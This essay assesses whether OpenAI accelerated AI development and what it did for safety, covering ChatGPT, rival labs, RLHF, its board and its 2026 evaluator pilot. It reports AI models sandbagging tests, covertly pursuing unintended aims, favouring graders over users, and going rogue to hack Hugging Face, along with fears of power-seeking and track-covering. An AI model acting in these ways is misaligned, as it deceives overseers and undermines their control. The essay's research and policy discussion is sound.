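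The early launch also did not make OpenAI's models more capable. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching GPT-4, so it must have had a version of the model by about September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. The ChatGPT that people took for the frontier in December 2022 was weaker than the system OpenAI was testing.

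OpenAI knew it might be making a race worse. In the same report, it listed lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and shorter AI timelines as dangers of racing, and called these one reason for the six months of work. It also hired expert forecasters to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect the pace of the field. They expected a further six-month delay and quieter publicity to reduce acceleration. OpenAI launched in March anyway. It said it had learned from recent launches, presumably including ChatGPT, that quiet publicity doesn't always help when a new capability is easy to use.

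### How Google, Microsoft and investors responded

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch. Google had shown a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not released it to the general public. On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a public chatbot based on LaMDA, and in April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind. The technology behind Bard was older than ChatGPT, so OpenAI had mainly changed what Google was willing to release.

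Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine, built on an OpenAI model, the day after Google announced Bard. The chatbot soon insulted and threatened some users. Commenters on Paul Christiano's January 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued about why it behaved so much worse than ChatGPT. Some thought Microsoft had not trained it with human feedback, the method OpenAI used to make ChatGPT more helpful and polite. One replied that even simpler methods could have produced something much better. If that commenter was right, Microsoft released a system it already knew how to improve. This is better evidence of carelessness than Bard is, but it depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained the system.

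Microsoft's interest in OpenAI went back much further. In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI evaluate and promote Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Companies usually take months to negotiate a deal of that size, so the talks may have started before the launch, though ChatGPT's success could still have affected the terms.

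The effect of ChatGPT on total investment is much harder to measure. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) put private US investment in AI at $109.1 billion in 2024, but a single year's total doesn't show how much of that money would have come without ChatGPT. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a cycle in which investors pay for better computers, companies use them to train more capable models, and those models attract more users and investment. ChatGPT fits this pattern well, but so do several other products.

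The longest data series on training computation gives little sign that OpenAI changed the pace of AI development. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that the computation used to train the most advanced models doubled about every six months over 15 years. This growth began well before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI's defenders can reasonably say that it joined an existing trend.

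But a steady trend doesn't show that OpenAI made no difference. Over the same period, frontier companies roughly tripled their spending on computing every year. At that rate, spending grows about 59,000-fold in ten years, so work that a research grant could fund at first soon needs money that only very large companies and their investors can provide. Without a commercial success like ChatGPT, growth might have slowed. The steady trend is therefore consistent both with OpenAI having made no difference and with ChatGPT having sustained the growth.

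More spending may also push some labs out while making the leading companies compete harder. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that the largest investors extend their lead when they spend more, because smaller developers can't keep up.

### The labs that came out of OpenAI

In late 2020 Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues to found Anthropic. They said they were leaving over safety, and many OpenAI employees took this as a criticism of Altman. According to The News International, Musk said in July 2026 that the group had lost trust in Altman's leadership.

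To Vima also describes years of quarrels over power and credit. In 2017 Musk asked for a list of what each employee had contributed, and OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff, which Amodei thought cruel. One of those dismissed later co-founded Anthropic. That autumn Amodei considered resigning when Brockman proposed selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China. When Brockman wanted to work on the language models, Amodei and his sister kept him out. Before Amodei left, Altman came to his house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

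Safety and personal conflict are hard to separate here, because someone who distrusts a company's leaders will also worry about what they might do with a dangerous technology. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting companies that sell products with companies that work for the public good by doing safety research and addressing the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, and even by this standard Anthropic would be a competitor.

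Anthropic became a strong competitor. In July 2026 Musk admitted that he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic and said that no other company had released a model as good as its best (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI and learned there how to train large language models. Without OpenAI, some of them might have started a lab anyway, but probably later and with less experience. So the effects of OpenAI's founding also include most of what Anthropic has added to the race, as well as whatever it has done to make AI safer.

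Daily Sabah describes how each company has since reacted to the other. Around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, because OpenAI had done well with them. After Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool Claude Code in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into Codex, its own programming tool. In 2026 both companies filed to go public within about a week of each other. The feud is also personal. At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman and Amodei refused to join hands with each other when the prime minister asked everyone on stage to do so. In the race model's terms, the enmity between them is high.

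When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, its directors spoke to Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic under his leadership. A former OpenAI executive later testified that the board considered the idea "extremely briefly". News of the talks angered many OpenAI employees and worsened relations between the companies.

OpenAI had less to do with the creation of xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 and which is now part of SpaceX. His quarrel with Altman may have made him more eager to compete, but he was already trying to control an AI lab before OpenAI existed. Other senior staff have left OpenAI to found competitors. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

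It is unclear whether these rivals have made each other less careful. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of the safety policies that leading developers publish. xAI had once promised to release models only if they were dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. It later replaced this threshold with a general promise to judge whether the risks were acceptable. Anthropic had required a comprehensive safety assessment whenever a model's effective training computation grew fourfold. It switched to risk reports every three to six months and did not mention in its announcement that it had dropped the earlier trigger. Competitive pressure could explain both changes, but companies also rewrite policies that have worked badly. xAI's original threshold was so lenient that dropping it may have made little difference.

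### Musk's verdict

In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk said that creating OpenAI, and Anthropic's later departure from it, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", which he had not intended. He seemed to regard Anthropic's success as the main evidence. He did not say how much sooner AI had arrived as a result, or what would have happened otherwise.

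He added that all roads seemed to lead to the acceleration of AI, and that he might as well join in. This weakens his confession, because if he is right, AI would have accelerated without OpenAI too, and his own decision made less difference than he suggested. Musk also owns an AI company, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* noted that his new optimism about AI "conveniently serves his own interests". His statement is good evidence that OpenAI did not do what he had wanted, but weak evidence of how much it accelerated AI.

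### Would similar models have come anyway?

Without OpenAI, another company would probably have trained a very large language model fairly soon. Training GPT-3 cost about $12 million in computing, not counting failed attempts and preliminary experiments. Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta spent only $1.7 million in 2022 on the equivalent run for OPT-175B, its deliberate copy of GPT-3. Meta used newer chips that were up to six times as efficient, which could have cut the cost to $2 million and so explain most of the fall. At that price, many companies could have afforded to train such a model just to see what happened.

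Many of the methods were public too. Google had published the transformer in 2017, and in September 2019 Nvidia released Megatron-LM, the code it had used to train a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that Google, OpenAI and Meta together had produced a large share of the ideas behind language models. Without OpenAI, Google and Meta would still have been working on them.

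Some of this evidence depends on OpenAI, however. Nvidia based its model closely on GPT-2. Meta copied a design that OpenAI had already shown to work, and still published its model two years after GPT-3. Without a successful example, a company would have had to risk millions of dollars on a model that might have been only slightly better than a small one. Falling costs make that risk easier to take, but they don't remove it.

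### Estimates of the shift

A few people have tried to put numbers on parts of OpenAI's effect.

| What moved | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, compared with what experts would have expected | 11 months early (5–17) | Cottier's two readings of computing trends and one researcher's remark |
| Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models | 6 months sooner (1–18) | Cottier's judgement, based partly on Irving's account |
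| The next discovery of GPT-3's abilities or the scaling research behind it, had OpenAI not published | 6 months after OpenAI (1–18) | Case studies by Rethink Priorities |
| The launch of a popular OpenAI chatbot | About 15 weeks sooner | Four unnamed people in the Daily Sabah version of the Reuters story |
| AGI, because of the ChatGPT launch | 1–4 weeks sooner | Christiano's overall guess, which covers extra investment and other effects of the launch |
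| AGI, because of the ChatGPT launch | 8–16 weeks sooner | Oliver Habryka's estimate, which gives more weight to racing |

The last two come from an exchange in early 2023 between Christiano and Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong. Habryka thought ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all investment in AI, including spending inside large companies. Habryka guessed that this total was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. After allowing for other effects of the launch, he raised his estimate to one to four weeks.

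Habryka argued that the extra money would go towards AGI more directly than most AI spending and so should count for three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by this factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka added more for the chance that ChatGPT had started a serious race. Another commenter thought Habryka's figure for total investment was far too high, since the large technology companies could not hire people or build data centres fast enough to spend that much. Christiano's and Habryka's estimates are rough guesses by well-informed people, who disagreed mainly about how much one event can change the course of an industry.

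Christiano argued that the public had badly underestimated language models and would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. Later reports of a planned March 2023 launch support his argument. If the whole boom had started 15 weeks later, AGI would have been delayed by at most 15 weeks, and probably less, because chip factories and power stations take years to build and would not all have been delayed by the same amount. The effect could have been larger only if a later launch had set off a smaller boom. That is possible, because luck and timing affect how the public responds to a product, but GPT-4 was a better model and would probably have impressed people at least as much.

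Habryka was more worried about competition than about lost weeks. He thought Microsoft and Google would be less careful than the specialist labs, and that regulation would be harder to pass once both were committed to AI. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome regulation that smaller rivals can't afford, and that a sudden wave of powerful AI products might make the public demand regulation.

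Each of these estimates removes one event and leaves the rest of OpenAI in place, so none covers its founding. Removing OpenAI entirely would also remove GPT-2, Anthropic as we know it, and whatever people like Irving took to other labs, so the delay could be longer than six months. But Sutskever, Amodei and others might have stayed at Google and persuaded it to build large language models, which would shorten the delay. Better chips alone would have made a GPT-3-sized model cheap by 2022, so a delay of one or two years in such models is plausible, but a much longer one is hard to defend.

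The delay to AGI would probably have been shorter. A company that discovered the value of scale in 2022 would have had better chips than OpenAI had in 2020, and could have moved on quickly to something like GPT-4. Researchers would then have had less time to study each generation of models before the next.

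## What OpenAI has done for AI safety

OpenAI may have left safety researchers with less time, but it has also done safety work. Its defenders credit it with a method for training AI on human judgements, several public promises, and products that got ordinary people arguing about AI. OpenAI deserves less credit for anything that somebody else would soon have done, or that it later dropped.

OpenAI has made many promises and outsiders can check few of them, so it is also easy to count announcements as effects. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, joined the board of its non-profit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said that his joining was not an endorsement, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

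### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, an AI system (the agent) tries different actions and receives a numerical reward for doing well. This works if the reward is easy to write down, like the score in a video game. But nobody has a formula for how well an egg is scrambled, and if the formula is slightly wrong, the agent may learn to collect reward without doing what its designers wanted.

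In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the formula with a person who only had to say which of two attempts looked better. Three of the six authors worked at DeepMind. The method repeats four steps.

1. The agent acts, and the program cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or skips the pair.
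3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips in a way that predicts the person's choices.
4. The agent trains to raise its predicted score, which produces new behaviour for the person to compare.

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of a and b, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so no lead gives more than 95%.

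On eight simulated robot tasks, agents that learned from 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent trained on comparisons beat an ordinarily trained one at the racing game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. They ran each human experiment only once, so luck may have affected individual results.

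The method could fail when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent had maximised that part.

The idea would probably have come without OpenAI. Other researchers had already trained agents from human comparisons on simpler tasks, Christiano had been writing about the approach since 2015, and half of the paper's authors worked at DeepMind. But someone still had to make it cheap enough to use. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for the same experiment.

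### The dispute over its effects

The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI finished its first project applying it to language models in 2019. RLHF also made ChatGPT easier to sell by making it more helpful and polite.

Christiano defended the work in January 2023. He recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to remove that obstacle so that people could start on the harder problem of supervising an AI whose work humans can't evaluate. Some proposed solutions, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also involve training AI on such judgements. He thought it was hard to make progress on them without first building the simple version and seeing how it failed.

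Oliver Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so was probably responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. It had been hard to stop earlier chatbots from saying controversial things, and in his view safety researchers had solved this commercial problem for the industry. The only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

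Christiano gave more credit to ChatGPT's ease of use and the public's surprise. He argued that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. OpenAI had released a model trained on highly rated examples and then, just before ChatGPT, a successor trained with a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between the two. Another commenter had tested the earlier model and found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on its first day. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training method, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

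One critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing AI capabilities if they would not have. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that work is bad on balance only if its harms outweigh its benefits. He is right, but this means the work deserves less credit, as well as less blame, than if RLHF would never have existed without it. If OpenAI brought RLHF forward by two years, safety researchers had two extra years to build on it, and companies had the same extra time to sell it.

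Christiano had expected the more ambitious safety methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He therefore found it fairly persuasive that he could have left RLHF to others and worked on something else in the meantime. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent, or a few days. He thought the strongest argument that people like him had done harm was that they helped train language models at all, which is a criticism of OpenAI more than of RLHF.

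His worries about rewards have since grown. In his 2026 statement, Christiano wrote that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could motivate the agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. He thought recent incidents showed that the danger was more than theoretical. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. RLHF has not solved this problem, but his statement isn't evidence that RLHF caused it, because he was warning about reinforcement learning in general, including training that uses no human comparisons.

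### Recent research on deceptive models

OpenAI has done some of its most useful recent safety research with Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models scheme, or secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend. In a study published in September 2025, the two organisations trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to recall and reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting, then tested them in more than 180 situations unlike those in training. In one, a model encountered information that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well on a chemistry test, which gave it an incentive to get answers wrong on purpose.

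Covert behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the trained models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers showed that models behave better when they do. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a later joint study in which models, as reinforcement learning went on, increasingly favoured whatever the grader seemed to reward. This behaviour, which could take priority over a user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders, is close to what Christiano feared.

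Other labs also study deception, so similar findings would probably have appeared without OpenAI. But outsiders can't retrain o3 or watch it change during training unless OpenAI lets them, and the company allowed results to be published that make its own training look risky. It deserves more credit for that access than for the idea for the experiments.

### The Charter, GPT-2 and the computing pledge

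In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage before AGI could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

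In the race model, a lab that would gladly help a careful rival win has very low enmity, so a believable promise of this sort would make every team safer. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safe enough and close enough, and no outsider can force it to act. In the same document, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so it committed to competing until it judged that a rival met those conditions.

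The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn it since. But it no longer seems to guide the company much. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, set out five new principles without mentioning the clause. Altman expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, because a company can collaborate with its rivals and then go back to competing. OpenAI has shifted its emphasis towards economic benefits since 2018, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*.

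By 2026, the conditions for the promise had become plausible. Christiano cited OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Anthropic, founded by people who had left OpenAI over safety, was at least OpenAI's equal. But the conditions are so flexible that OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is not clearly ahead or clearly safer, and so keep the promise without ever doing anything.

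The clause may still have had some effect on OpenAI's staff, who could quote it at their managers. Critics have focused more on another change in wording, OpenAI's removal of "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024 (Fortune, 2026). The Charter had already stated the mission without that word in 2018, so the new filing mostly matched the statement to the Charter's wording.

The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a better example of OpenAI doing what it said it would. In February it announced the model but published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions over the following months, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had already published their own copy in August, so the delay gave OpenAI little control.

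Altman now calls the original worry "misplaced", but he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger systems so that society can adapt to each one. OpenAI has kept to this practice, but a company with products to sell would want to do the same, so it is hard to know how much of it to count as a safety measure. Google was more cautious than OpenAI with its own chatbot until ChatGPT came out.

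In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In its most specific promise, OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. One defender of Open Philanthropy's grant wrote that the pledge showed the grant had been worthwhile.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded, and OpenAI did not keep it. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 5% of the total a year later and less than 0.1% by mid-2027. In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received close to its promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get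 computing power for crucial research. OpenAI deserves credit for the work the team published in its ten months, but almost none for the promise.

### Whether ChatGPT gave society time to prepare

Andrew Critch, who has helped to found several organisations working on existential risk, took the unusual view in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that OpenAI had reduced that risk on balance, mainly by releasing products that were useful but made obvious mistakes. People who had only had abstract warnings could now argue about a chatbot they had used and seen fail. He also thought OpenAI's testimony to Congress had helped, and he liked the pressure the Charter put on the company.

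Critch had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and he thought humanity had less than a 10% chance of surviving the next 50 years without a major international effort to regulate AI. So he valued the public debate largely because it might lead to such an effort. He also worried that people attacked OpenAI mostly because it was so visible, and that this would teach other companies to say less.

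Critch's critics can answer that ChatGPT alerted investors and competitors as well as voters. Critch himself thought Microsoft had deployed AI so recklessly that the government should probably ban it from doing so at scale. But Microsoft's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, and ChatGPT's launch had helped rush the whole industry, so it is hard to credit OpenAI for the debate without also blaming it for some of the haste.

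Suppose, to use invented figures, that without OpenAI the public would have noticed AI 18 months later and AGI would arrive 6 months later. Then OpenAI gave society 12 more months of debate before AGI, but left 6 fewer months for research. If it instead brought AGI forward by the full 18 months, society gained no time for debate. Critch's argument holds only if OpenAI brought public attention forward by clearly more than it brought AGI forward. It probably did, because public attention can shift much faster than the supply of chips.

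The gain is smaller if we judge only the ChatGPT launch, since GPT-4 would probably have got the public's attention about 15 weeks later anyway. Christiano thought getting such attention a week earlier did no great harm and might even be good, but by the same reasoning the benefit was also small.

The debate has so far produced less than Critch hoped. In September 2026 Christiano was still calling for national and international coordination to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

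Learning from fallible products also becomes more dangerous as the products improve. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned around the start of October 2026. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this no longer works for systems as capable as today's. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. Critch was writing about chatbots whose errors were mostly harmless, so he and Robinson could both be right about the systems they had in mind.

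### The record in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. Safety staff who work closely with researchers may be able to change a model while it is still in training, but they may also find it harder to object when their manager is responsible for getting the research done. The new structure alone does not show which happened.

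Later that month OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had gone rogue during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. The alarm this caused led to much of what the company has since done for safety. Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", backed Anthropic's call for the industry to slow down, and ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay*, reported that the listing was delayed because of concern about AI safety. Delaying a listing can be expensive, but companies also do it for ordinary financial reasons.

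Christiano's appointment came in the same weeks. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, noted that the company's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general required it to add a director who sat only on the non-profit's board, and that it did so about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI would have appointed somebody anyway. But the agreement did not require it to choose a prominent safety researcher who thought the industry was not on track to make AI acceptably safe, and OpenAI deserves some credit for that choice.

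Constantin reported that around the start of October, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. This is stronger evidence than any of the promises, because OpenAI gave up something valuable while its rivals were competing hard. It would be stronger still if outsiders knew how badly the model failed and whether OpenAI would have launched it if the Hugging Face attack hadn't happened.

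On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to AP, the company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

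Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect secrets, and an employee can break a sensible rule for a good reason. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have dismissed a product manager for a similar breach. Even a justified dismissal can make other safety staff more reluctant to talk to evaluators, and OpenAI was about to invite in several groups of them.

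OpenAI announced them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The description of the terms below also draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the long extracts quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
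| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to find and fix problems during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

This improves on testing a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The new assessors can examine unfinished models and some of the data from their training.

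The outside assessors will still have much less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

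The pilot also falls short of what the research organisation GovAI recommended in September in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*: continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Six weeks or four months is enough to examine a few claims, but OpenAI could change its practices the week after the assessors leave.

OpenAI can't take all the credit for the idea, because Altman made his promise after Anthropic had made a similar one. OpenAI also presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz still thought OpenAI deserved praise for choosing credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to act. There are no findings to judge yet, because Apollo's team has four months, which will end in March 2027 if it started work on the day of the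 announcement.

Much will depend on the rules for publishing Apollo's findings. Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Because of the October dismissals, some employees may prefer not to give Apollo information.

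## What the board seat achieved

Unlike outside assessors, who can publish what they find at OpenAI, the board can replace the chief executive. That is one reason Open Philanthropy valued Karnofsky's seat more than anything its money would pay for. But he was one of several directors, and he left two years before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. To judge the grant, we have to separate what Karnofsky did from what other directors did after he left.

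### What one director can do

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jurors in Musk's lawsuit that the directors of a non-profit owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and that they oversee its officers rather than manage it themselves (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). One of their most important duties is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and they may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was conventional.

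A director's single vote changes the result only when the others are almost evenly split. Directors have more influence before a vote, when they can ask for documents, question managers, and raise subjects that nobody else wants to discuss. They can also delay decisions. OpenAI's founders set up the non-profit in Delaware, where a board can normally act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, so one reluctant director can make the others meet and hear the objections. Because non-profit boards usually elect their own new members, a departing director can also recommend a successor.

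The board's powers depend on other people's cooperation. A director who visits once a week knows mostly what the managers choose to tell him. The staff may refuse to work for whomever the board appoints, and a lab that needs billions of dollars for computing can't easily defy the investors who provide it. Venture investors often negotiate a contractual right to name a replacement director or veto certain decisions. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have obtained anything similar.

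### Karnofsky's years on the board

In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber pieced together the board's membership from tax filings, archived web pages and announcements. The last row of the table comes from Toner's (2023) thread announcing her resignation.

| Date | Directors | Weight of one vote |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | Altman, Brockman, Clark, Karnofsky, Musk, Sutskever | 1 in 6 |
| Late February 2018 | Altman, Brockman, Karnofsky, Sutskever | 1 in 4 |
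| March 2019 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley, Sutskever, Zilis | 1 in 8 |
| Early November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | 1 in 6 |
| End of November 2023 | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor | 1 in 3 |

Chris Clark was OpenAI's first chief operating officer, Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley is a technology entrepreneur. Shivon Zilis was an adviser to OpenAI who also worked for Musk. The sources don't always agree. On the same day in March 2019, an OpenAI announcement listed Zilis as a director and the company's new homepage listed someone else in her place.

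Karnofsky's vote mattered most just after Musk left, but even then Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could outvote him three to one. No record of his votes has become public.

The best evidence that Karnofsky tried to change OpenAI's course is an email from the 2017 power struggle. On 22 September, Zilis told Musk what Altman had said to her about fundraising. According to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, but had not firmly committed. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million.

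This is third-hand, since Zilis was reporting Altman's account of what Karnofsky had said. The $100 million was Altman's number. The day before, he had told Musk that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit, which gave him a reason to make donations sound plentiful. But elsewhere in the same message, he was sure only of raising tens of millions.

Even if the email is accurate, Karnofsky's offer probably didn't keep OpenAI a non-profit in 2017. Two days earlier, Musk had said he would stop paying for what might become the others' start-up. By the morning of the 22nd, eight hours before she mentioned Karnofsky, Zilis had told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the non-profit. Karnofsky could have made a difference only if he had spoken to Altman earlier and strengthened his resistance. Open Philanthropy's database shows no later grant to OpenAI, so the extra money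 never came. At OpenAI's 2018 spending rate, $100 million would have lasted less than two years.

In March 2019, with Karnofsky on the board, OpenAI created a for-profit arm after all. It called this a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. A year earlier, Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times the investment, which would have limited someone who invested $10 million to receiving $500 million.

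A draft of the announcement, which Altman sent to Musk, described several other safeguards. The non-profit's board would control the company. Investors and employees would sign an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came before their own returns. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on questions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. If three of the eight directors had owned stakes, each of the others would have had one vote in five on those questions, instead of one in eight. It is unclear how OpenAI applied this rule to Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, worked there until late 2020.

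Karnofsky may have agreed to a company he had never wanted on condition that it had these safeguards, or he may simply have lost the argument. The other directors had their own reasons for wanting the safeguards. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator. Directors with that concern might have put a non-profit in charge even without Karnofsky.

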